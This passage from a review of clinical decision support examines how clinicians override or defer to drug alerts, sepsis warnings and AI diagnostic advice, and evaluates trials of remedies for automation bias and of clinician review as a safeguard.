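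| **Drugs risky for older patients** | 2–87% | 14–57% |

In one of those studies, intensive care clinicians overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts, and 87.5% of those overrides were appropriate. They overrode 2.3% of alerts about drugs for older patients, but only 14.3% of those overrides were appropriate. Override rates alone therefore don't show whether clinicians were right to override the alerts.

Hospitals with similar override rates can also differ widely in how often those overrides are appropriate. At a teaching hospital described in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions. About half the alerts concerned one combination of two types of blood thinner. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. By contrast, *Understanding physicians'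 behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that prescribers overrode 78.2% of kidney-related alerts, and that only 29.4% of the 289 overrides examined were appropriate.

Inappropriate overrides are associated with more harm than appropriate ones. Poly and colleagues describe a study of dose alerts in which there were 5.0 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones. Some of the difference may be because reviewers are more likely to call an override inappropriate when the patient is already vulnerable.

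A study at an emergency department in Seoul comes closest to testing the problem in the invented example. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed the records behind 382 alerts, mostly about doses. Only 28 were relevant to the patient, and doctors followed 13 of those and ignored 15. They also overrode 340 irrelevant alerts, so 96% of their overrides were justified even though they ignored more than half of the relevant alerts. In eight other cases, they responded inappropriately to an irrelevant alert.

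The researchers chose alerts that doctors often overrode, so alerts in general may be more relevant than these. The reviewers also agreed only modestly about which alerts were relevant and which responses were appropriate. The study still shows that a computer log can miss what doctors do after accepting an alert. The log listed 182 of the alerts as accepted, but in at least 155 of those cases a doctor ordered the same drug again within 48 hours.

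### Is it fatigue?

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts after seeing many that were irrelevant or false. The sheer number of alerts makes it plausible that clinicians experience this. In two Saudi hospitals, decision support software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, and clinicians overrode 95% of all alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*.

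A high override rate does not show that clinicians' responses to alerts have worsened. Doctors who override 90% of alerts on their first day and 90% a year later may simply be getting bad alerts. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews had a working definition of alert fatigue, and that one used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue. They propose looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

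Few studies have that kind of data. In the outpatient kidney study, prescribers who received more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among those who received fewer. Fatigue could explain this pattern, but so could differences between patients. A doctor who treats many people with long-standing kidney disease will see the same alert repeatedly, including for drugs she has already considered.

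More specific alerts would help whether or not fatigue is why clinicians ignore them. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* cites a review in which the share of alerts that were right ranged from 8% to 83%, and was higher when the software used laboratory results and other information about the patient. In a comparison of two commercial systems on the same patients, the more personalised one produced 93% fewer alerts and detected more of the real problems. Hospitals can therefore sometimes reduce false alarms without missing more real problems.

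### Thirty-eight and a half tablets

In July 2013, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease entered the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) children's hospital for a routine colonoscopy. He regularly took the antibiotic Septra to prevent infections, and his usual dose was one tablet. HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015) contains the opening of the best-known account of the case, by the physician Robert Wachter.

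The patient's doctor ordered 5 mg per kilogram, which the computer converted to 193 mg, but the tablets contained 160 mg. Hospital policy did not let the pharmacist simply approve an order that differed from the tablet size by more than 5%, according to a passage from Wachter on the blog Isegoria. The pharmacist asked the doctor to order 160 mg instead.

The doctor typed 160, but the order was still set to milligrams per kilogram. The boy weighed 38.6 kilograms, so the computer calculated a dose of about 6,180 mg, or 38½ tablets. Both the doctor and the pharmacist clicked past overdose alerts. Another extract from Wachter on the blog Slackfeed (2015) explains that the hospital could have made the software block doses far above the published maximum but had decided not to.

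The order went to a pharmacy robot, which collected and packaged the tablets as ordered, according to an extract on Rough Type. A pharmacist counting them by hand might have questioned such an absurd number.

GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) recounts that the dose seemed large to the nurse and that she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the barcode instead, and the system confirmed the dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, then gave him the tablets. He later had a seizure but survived.

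The doctor and pharmacist gave too little weight to the software's warnings. The nurse relied too heavily on the barcode check, which could show that the tablets matched the order but not that the order was safe. Every step after the pharmacist's approval relied on the same mistaken order, so several of the safeguards had little chance of catching the error. The 5% rule contributed to the overdose because it required a second entry to correct a difference of 33 mg.

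The hospital's investigation also found an overly complex ordering program, a busy satellite pharmacy, a nurse working on an unfamiliar floor, and a culture that may have discouraged people from questioning the computer, according to KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015). More alerts would not have solved these problems. A dose limit might have stopped the order before it reached the pharmacist.

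### What happened when clinicians answered a sepsis alert

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) scans patients' records for signs of sepsis and flags patients for a clinician to evaluate. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts across 469,419 patient encounters and identified 82% of patients with sepsis. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. That is far from perfect, but better than the widely used Epic sepsis model, for which an outside test found that only 12% of alerts were right.

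Clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts, 73% of them within three hours, even though most of the alerts were wrong. One reason may be that the developers had listened to clinicians' complaints. At the hospital in that study, the system waited for a sign of organ damage before producing an alert.

In 2022, Adams and colleagues published a study of whether prompt responses to alerts from TREWS, a sepsis alert system, were associated with better outcomes. TREWS had monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose clinicians had responded within three hours.

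The study did not assign clinicians to respond quickly or slowly, so it does not prove that prompt responses saved lives. A clinician may respond late because the ward is short of staff, the symptoms are confusing, or the patient is already dying of something else. Any of these could raise the death rate even if the delay had no effect. Statistical adjustment can help only with recorded differences. Some later descriptions still treat the study as proof, including *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, which states that prompt responses reduced mortality.

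Another limitation is that every patient in the comparison had a TREWS alert. Even if a prompt response did save lives, the study can't show how many of the clinicians who responded promptly would have recognised sepsis just as quickly without the software.

Randomised studies of other systems provide better evidence that alerts speed up treatment. The internal medicine review describes a study of 598 emergency patients in which a sepsis flag, combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist, reduced the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The pharmacist may have contributed as much as the flag. In a Thai trial, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time to antibiotics fell by only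 four minutes.

The evidence on deaths is less secure. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* combined 36 studies and estimated that sepsis alerts reduce the risk of death by 29%. Only six of the studies were randomised trials, and the analysis used the results of the other 30 as its starting point, so the estimate depends heavily on weaker evidence. The apparent benefit was smallest in intensive care, where it could have been due to chance. Clinicians there already watch patients closely, so they are less likely to learn something new from an alert.

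### When a simple rule beats an expert

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument for deferring to a formula in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts about a person, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines those facts. The rule might be a points score or an equation fitted to earlier cases. In almost all of the roughly 20 studies Meehl reviewed, the rules did as well as the experts or better.

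*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies in health and human behaviour, found that rules were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Rules were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in only 6% to 16%. Experience did not remove the rules' advantage. One likely reason is that a rule always gives the same facts the same weight, while an expert may judge two identical cases differently when tired or after a memorable patient.

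This is a strong argument for using rules to make predictions, but not necessarily for using them to choose treatments. A model can accurately predict which sepsis patients will die without showing which dose would save them. Grove and colleagues also found that experts and rules did about equally well in many studies, so a doctor who prefers her own prediction will often lose little accuracy.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested why people reject rules that would help them. In several of their experiments, participants used application data to predict how well business students would do. Only some first saw how accurately a statistical model made such predictions. All then chose whether to use the model or a person's judgement for later predictions that could earn them money.

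Participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen that its mistakes were smaller on average than people's. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human forecaster who made similar errors. Clinicians can easily see false alarms, but they may not see the benefit of a true alert because the bad outcome never happens. They could therefore develop algorithm aversion even to an alert that does more good than harm.

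But the participants were not clinicians, and they had to rely entirely on either the model or a person. A doctor can take some of the advice or look for more information. Some doctors may also dislike advice from software without rejecting it, like the radiologists in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues.

The AHRQ review contains more direct evidence that doctors are reluctant to defer. Their reasons for not using medication alerts included mistrust, the preferences of senior colleagues and a feeling that alerts intruded on their autonomy. Doctors also complained that alerts were outdated or irrelevant, so the same doctor may be reluctant to defer for both good and bad reasons.

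Clinicians often seem to defer to advice that is specific and easy to follow, judging by their responses to alerts about patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%). They accepted 96% when the patient had never taken this type of painkiller, but only 40% when the patient had. Clinicians who overrode the alerts may have reasoned that the patient had tolerated such drugs before, which is relevant but doesn't prove that another course is safe. A general dislike of algorithms would not easily explain this pattern.

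### Facts outside the record, and missing evidence of benefit

Meehl himself recognised that experts sometimes have information that a formula leaves out. In his example, an equation predicts that a professor will probably go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the equation. Similarly, a clinician might know that a patient has vomited his tablets, or that a family has decided to stop aggressive treatment but nobody has yet entered the decision in the record.

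Clinicians may know an important fact that the software lacks. This is a good reason to let them override it, but it doesn't justify every override. Doctors may think they have found such a fact when they have only found a detail that makes the case feel unusual. In the LOGIC-2 insulin trial, researchers judged most of the nurses' larger dose changes unjustified. A useful test is whether the clinician can name a fact that the software lacked and explain why it should change the decision.

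Clinicians also object that accurate predictions may not help patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts measured what happened in practice. Yin and Ho (2026) also graded 52 studies of AI for bladder cancer in *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*. Of these, 31 had tested a model only on data from the place that developed it, two were prospective, and none was a randomised trial. A doctor who ignores such a model may be applying the standard she would apply to a new drug.

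The objection is weaker for established prescribing software. AHRQ found moderate evidence that medication alerts reduce prescribing and other medication errors, but weaker evidence that they prevent injuries. For drug interaction alerts, *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* describes the effect on patients as unproven. Its search covered 1990 to the end of 2024 and found only eight eligible controlled studies. Hospitals have years of records of clinicians overriding these alerts, but much less evidence of what would have happened to patients if the clinicians had followed them.

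## Explanations, warnings and training: what changes reliance

Making clinicians more sceptical of software in general might reduce commission errors, but it would also lead them to dismiss more sound alerts, and they already dismiss some. The invented clinician from the break-even example is right 95% of the time when the software's advice is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. Suppose a warning on every screen lowers the first figure to 92% and raises the second to 60%. If the software is right in 90% of cases, her overall accuracy falls from 90.5% to 88.8%. The warning would improve her accuracy only if the software were wrong in more than about 23% of cases.

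A good remedy therefore has to reduce how often clinicians accept wrong advice without reducing how often they accept correct advice. Researchers have tested several remedies, mostly in diagnosis, but few have measured both effects.

### Explanations

An explanation should show a clinician when a model has reached its answer for a bad reason. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from hundreds of details in patients' records. One of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest. The prediction could go wrong if visiting patterns changed, and a doctor who saw the reason on the screen would know to discount the prediction.

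*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians use explanations this way. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states each read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was contributing to it. According to The Hospitalist, the first two cases came without AI, the next six with AI predictions and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

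Three of the six AI cases used a standard model, and the other three used a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations, which are supposed to show what in the X-ray influenced a prediction. The other 231 saw only the predictions. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the other results.

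| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| **Biased model** | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Explanations reduced that loss by about two points, a difference that was not statistically significant. A small benefit is still possible, and it would matter. If the figures in the table were exact, a hospital using predictions alone would need them to be as good as the standard model's for about 80% of patients to avoid lowering overall accuracy. With explanations, it would need this for about 67%. But the drop from 80% to 67% depends on two small differences that may be due to chance.

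In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Sarah Jabbour points out that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the prediction. That is hard with a marked X-ray, because the marks show which area the model based its prediction on, and the prediction can be wrong even when that area is the right part of the lung.

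Later results are no more encouraging about this kind of explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, judged only eight studies to be at low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with an explanation added. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, and because the surgeons always saw the explanation last, it could have come from looking at the scan again. Explanations also made little difference to how much intensive care doctors changed their fluid and vasopressor doses in response to the AI Clinician's recommendations.

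Explanations may be more useful in insulin dosing, where they can show which facts about the patient led to a dose. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that varies the information about a patient and records how the recommended dose changes. It uses these changes to estimate how much each fact, and each pair of facts, contributed. A clinician who clicks on the recommendation sees the ten most important items. In a test with eight clinicians, junior doctors chose doses more accurately and became more confident with the system's help. Senior doctors also became more confident, but their accuracy barely changed.

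There is also a problem with how the system produces its explanations. Doctors on the team objected to early versions that conflicted with medical knowledge, so the engineers added penalties for such conflicts. In simplified form, the program looks for the explanation that minimises

mismatch with the model's actual behaviour + λ × conflict with medical rules

A larger λ gives the medical rules more weight, which removes spurious explanations when the model is sound but the explanation method is noisy. If the model has learned something absurd, though, the same penalty could replace the absurd reason, such as the priest's visit in the mortality model, with a sensible one. The doctor would then lose the warning that an explanation is supposed to provide.

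*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a clearer benefit, but its participants saw only correct advice. An explanation that made people trust all advice more, whether or not it was correct, would have improved accuracy just as much.

### A traffic light beside the answer

Another approach is to tell clinicians how likely a particular answer is to be wrong. Qazi and colleagues tested this with 72 physicians, who each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Some physicians received a "nudge" when they opened a recommendation.

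The nudge showed physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests at the top of the panel and, below it, a numerical rating and a coloured light beside the recommendation. Both were based on the average of ratings by three language models from different families. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but short of 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT were usually right 80% of the time, an average of 70% would produce a red light and 90% an orange one.

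Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most promising result for any warning, although it comes from a preprint and the interval includes quite small effects.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over sound and faulty recommendations. If the nudge had no effect on scores for sound recommendations, it raised scores for faulty ones by about 15 points. It could also have raised scores for faulty recommendations by 20 points and lowered scores for sound ones by about five. The difference matters for a hospital whose software is usually right, because a loss on sound advice would affect far more patients than a gain on faulty advice.

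The researchers themselves inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, which probably made the errors easier for other models to detect. When a language model makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may well make the same one, and the light could then be orange or even green. A physician who trusts the light is relying on more software, so the light must correctly flag the answers that need checking.

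### When software withholds its answer

Software could instead hide the predictions most likely to be wrong, an approach called selective prediction. Developers usually estimate its benefit by simulation, assuming that a doctor who sees no prediction decides as well as she would have without the software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states.

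The patients again had acute respiratory failure. For each one, clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. They treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group of 125 clinicians saw every prediction. For three of the six patients, the other group of 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead them. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct.

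The results below cover only the decisions for which the model's prediction was likely to mislead.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct treatment decisions** | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| **Unneeded treatments given** | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| **Needed treatments missed** | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding bad predictions seems to have stopped clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatments, but they missed as many needed ones as clinicians who saw the bad predictions. The researchers note that missing a treatment may be the more harmful mistake in acute respiratory failure. Accuracy with hidden predictions was not significantly lower than accuracy without AI. This does not show that hiding them helped, because the researchers did not directly test the difference between accuracy with bad predictions hidden (55%) and shown (50%).

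When some predictions are hidden, the ones still shown can mislead the doctor. Suppose a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia. The model correctly gives heart failure a score of 90 out of 100. It gives pneumonia a score of 20, which is hidden because it is wrong. The doctor sees a strong explanation for the breathlessness and nothing about pneumonia, so she may give diuretics and forget the antibiotics. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the displayed conditions come to mind more easily. Clinicians may also read "defers to you" as "no disease found", even though the researchers required them to confirm beforehand that it meant neither yes nor no.

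The order of the cases could also explain the rise in missed treatments. The cases without AI always came first, and the share of missed treatments then rose by about the same amount in both groups. Clinicians might have missed more treatments in the later cases even without AI, because they were tiring or hurrying. A third group with no AI throughout would have shown whether this was the cause.

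Software on a real ward would not have access to the true diagnoses. It would have to use its own uncertainty estimates to select which answers to hide, so it would still show errors with low estimated uncertainty and would hide some correct answers that the doctor needed.

### Experience and training

Clinicians who had used decision support before seemed less affected by the missing predictions. When the software withheld its prediction, the share of needed treatments missed rose from 30% to 43% among clinicians without such experience and from 35% to 37% among those with it. The researchers did not test this difference, and the experienced users were older and more likely to be physicians, so their experience may not be the reason.

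If familiarity does help, training might produce the same benefit more quickly, but no good test of that exists yet. Everyone in the nudge trial had at least ten hours of training in using language models, and neither that trial nor the team's earlier one, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had an untrained comparison group.

### Who answers first

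A doctor who sees the software's answer first may judge the case with that answer in mind, an effect called anchoring. Asking her to commit to her own answer first may not stop her from deferring to the software. Participants in the Swedish ear study always answered first, and they still abandoned more than half of their correct diagnoses when the AI disagreed.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) compared seeing an AI's analysis before and after giving one's own, in 70 physicians. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case, compare its view with the physician's and comment on where they differed. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 answered first, using only ordinary references such as medical websites, and could revise their answers after seeing the AI's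 analysis.

Physicians who saw the AI first averaged 85%. Those who saw it second averaged 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The difference between the two groups' 85% and 82% scores was not significant, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On final diagnoses and next steps, the decisions most likely to affect treatment, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

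Part of the explanation may be that the AI anchored on the physicians' diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. This happened even though the model had been instructed to disregard the physician's answer. An AI that repeats a physician's diagnoses can't correct errors in them. One solution would be to give the model only the facts of the case and reveal its answer only after the physician has committed to a diagnosis. A conventional dose calculator doesn't have this problem, because its formula doesn't use the dose the doctor had in mind.

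The trial is poor evidence about how physicians respond to wrong advice, because the researchers planted no errors. The AI scored about 87% on its own, so physicians who deferred to it would have done well, and whichever order made them defer more would have looked better. Even so, when physicians answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, their scores on final diagnoses and next steps fell in 8% of cases and rose in 36%.

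### Reminding doctors that they are responsible

Clinicians might check advice more carefully if they expected to be held responsible for the result. Liu and Wu tested this in a trial of 96 Chinese physicians (*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, July 2026). Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, then saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise any diagnosis that differed from it.

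Before starting, three of the groups read a statement about how responsibility was divided between the clinician and the AI's developers. One statement placed it fully on the clinician, another split it equally, and a third, "dynamic" arrangement drew attention to responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group had no such intervention.

| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) |
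|---|---|---|
| **None specified (control)** | 59.2% | |
| **Fully the clinician's** | 59.6% | +0.4 points (−8.9 to 9.8) |
| **Shared equally** | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to 0.7) |
| **Raised at disagreement** | 71.7% | +12.5 points (4.3 to 20.7) |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference, which weakens the case that the threat of liability prevents automation bias. But with only 24 physicians in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate effect. The dynamic arrangement did much better. Its timing may explain this, although the other two groups also saw prompts before confirming their answers, so the wording could have mattered too.

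Liu and Wu think that sharing responsibility may have made physicians less vigilant, but they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt. Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups both revised their diagnoses more often than the control group, yet one group ended up, if anything, less accurate, and the other more accurate. These results are hard to interpret because the published data do not separate revisions towards right advice from revisions towards wrong advice.

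A reminder triggered by disagreement does not appear when the physician and the software make the same mistake, so the physician gets no chance to revise. The method also requires clinicians to enter their own answer first, which would slow down a nurse who confirms several insulin doses an hour.

### Letting doctors see the model's steps

Newer language models can search guidelines, use clinical calculators and examine parts of an image while working on a case. Researchers call such systems agentic. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether physicians trust a model more when they can see these steps.

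In one of their cases, a 24-year-old woman had a racing heartbeat and poorly controlled asthma. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the standard treatment. With tools, it searched for guidance on adenosine and asthma, found that the drug could dangerously narrow her airways, and recommended verapamil. The possible advantage is that a physician can check that reason against the guideline, which is harder to do with a marked X-ray.

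Three physicians reviewed 315 cases with images and compared the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model with and without tools. They preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 84% of all cases and 90% of treatment cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines. However, that version's final answers were right only 35% of the time.

| | With tools | Without tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answers that physicians ranked first** | 95% | 47% |
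| **Wrong answers that physicians ranked first** | 24% | 27% |

On these figures, visible tool use greatly increased trust in right answers without increasing trust in wrong ones. But the physicians only stated their trust, and made no diagnosis or treatment decisions that the advice could change. They also had to rank one of the three answers first, even if all three were wrong, so a wrong answer ranked first may only have been the least bad. The figures also don't isolate the effect of seeing the steps, because the tools changed the answers too.

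### Right advice and wrong advice compared

The table shows whether each remedy reduced acceptance of wrong advice without reducing acceptance of right advice. Where researchers did not measure acceptance, the table gives accuracy instead.

| Remedy | With wrong advice | With right advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Image-based explanations** | Accuracy 63.9%, against 61.7% without them; not significant | Accuracy 77.4%, against 75.9%, for a standard model that was not always right |
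| **Traffic light** | No separate result | No separate result |
| **Hiding likely errors** | Accuracy 55%, against 50%; missed treatments no lower | Little right advice lost, because the researchers knew the true diagnoses |
| **AI first instead of second** | No planted errors | Similar overall scores with mostly sound advice |
| **Reminder at disagreement** | No separate result | No separate result |
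| **Visible tool use** | 24% ranked first, against 27% | 95% ranked first, against 47% |

None of these remedies has passed the test in an experiment where clinicians made their own decisions. The traffic light and the reminder at disagreement have the best overall results, and both direct attention to particular cases instead of asking clinicians to be more suspicious in general. They are worth testing further because a targeted warning could in principle work without casting doubt on most sound advice. Changing the format of the advice is less promising, because physicians treating sepsis who saw several options or a list of treatments to avoid did no better than those without advice.

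For dosing software, a trial would need to measure how much the remedy changes doses both when the recommendation is right and when it is wrong. A warning that halves a doctor's movement towards a dangerous dose of vasopressor is of little use if it also halves movement towards the correct dose. For the traffic light, much of this evidence already exists, because every physician in that trial assessed both kinds of recommendation. Qazi and colleagues plan to release the data when the paper is published. Scoring the three sound cases separately from the three faulty ones would show whether the nudge helped physicians tell good recommendations from bad or only made them more suspicious of both.

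## Whether a clinician's approval works as a safeguard

To limit over-reliance on algorithms, hospitals usually require a clinician to approve each recommendation before it reaches the patient. This is a form of human oversight, in which a person monitors an algorithm and can correct or stop it. Regulators and vendors also rely on this approval, but most studies of people working with software do not measure how much it adds.

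### Noticing, knowing better and being able to act

To prevent harm, the clinician has to notice that a recommendation is wrong, know a better action, and have the time and authority to take it. Noticing is often not enough. The nurse in the Septra overdose had doubts but gave the tablets, and two junior physicians in the simulated intensive care unit gave in to a nurse after deciding to stop an unsafe dose.

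In a hypothetical example, software recommends 1,000 doses, of which 20 are wrong. The reviewer notices 80% of the wrong doses, knows a better dose for 90% of the ones she notices, and can act in time on 83% of those. She therefore corrects about 60% of the wrong doses (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.83), or 12 of the 20. The other 8 still reach patients, even though she does fairly well at every step.

She also changes some doses that were right. If she changes 5% of the 980 right doses, that is 49 unnecessary changes, and patients receive 57 bad doses instead of 20. If each unnecessary change did as much harm as a wrong dose from the software, patients would be better off without her review. Her review does good overall only if each error she corrects would have done at least four times as much harm as an unnecessary change (49 / 12). That may well be true, since many changes are a unit or two of insulin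 and an uncorrected error could be a tenfold overdose.

The balance changes as the software improves, even if the reviewer stays the same.

| Wrong doses per 1,000 | Wrong doses she corrects | Wrong doses she misses | Right doses she alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 60 | 40 | 45 |
| **20** | 12 | 8 | 49 |
| **2** | About 1 | About 1 | 50 |

When dosing software is very accurate, a clinician reviewing its doses has almost no errors to correct but just as many chances to make a correct dose wrong. In practice, clinicians might adapt by changing fewer doses. Nurses using LOGIC-Insulin, for example, seldom made large changes.

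In the Imperial simulation, physicians would have stopped 83% of unsafe doses and 29% of safe ones. If only 20 doses in 1,000 were unsafe, physicians stopping doses at those rates would stop about 17 unsafe doses and 284 safe ones. Both rates would probably be different on a ward, because the simulation's unsafe doses were deliberately extreme and physicians might trust software more if it seldom made mistakes. But a hospital that knew only the 83% figure could badly underestimate how many safe doses the review was stopping.

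### Better than the clinician, or better than both

Researchers can compare a clinician who uses software with a clinician working alone, or with the software working alone. The first comparison helps a hospital decide whether to buy the software. The second shows what the clinician contributes by reviewing the software's output. Suppose a clinician alone is right 70% of the time, the software alone 90%, and the clinician with the software 82%. The software has improved the clinician's accuracy by 12 percentage points, but the clinician's review has lowered the software's accuracy by 8.

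In a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies, clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the human-AI teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* (2026), an opinion article by a hospital physician. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* adds that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed its work to the other. Having a clinician only approve a finished recommendation is closer to handing over the work.

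Research across many fields has found similar results. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined over 100 experiments and expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. People with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination beat both when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

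The same team has repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53), meaning roughly that the average person with AI scored higher than 70% of those without it. The combination again did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the underlying figures may be wrong.

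Only 171 of the 1,955 results in that analysis included a measurement of the AI working alone, so the rest can't show whether the person improved on the AI's answers.

The medical results already described fit the pattern. Physicians treating sepsis chose the best plan far more often than the software did. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored slightly higher than the physicians who used it.

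These results don't transfer easily to a dose calculator. The 2026 analysis excluded rule-based aids and simple predictive models, and it covered tasks as different as writing and making decisions. In medicine, most of the research is about diagnosis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies by Strong, Rogers and colleagues, found fewer on treatment decisions. Average scores are also a poor measure of protection against rare disasters. A reviewer who slightly worsens many good doses but stops a lethal one could lower the average and still be worth having.

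### A trial in Kenyan clinics

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested clinicians using AI assistance with real patients at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most patients. They randomly assigned 52 officers to work with AI assistance and 51 to work without it.

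The officer entered notes, a diagnosis and a treatment plan, and GPT-4o checked them in the background, which reversed the usual order of review. It showed green for no issues, yellow for minor issues and red for a critical concern. The officer could read the suggestions, copy parts of them into the record, or ignore them.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or unsuitable prescription. Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds were lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

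The raw figures slightly favour the officers without AI, while the adjusted ones favour those with it, possibly because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another supplied 310 and 723. If patients at the first clinic tended to do worse whoever treated them, the raw comparison would make the AI look worse than it was. The adjusted estimate is fairer, but a result that changes direction with the analysis is not a firm basis for claiming a benefit.

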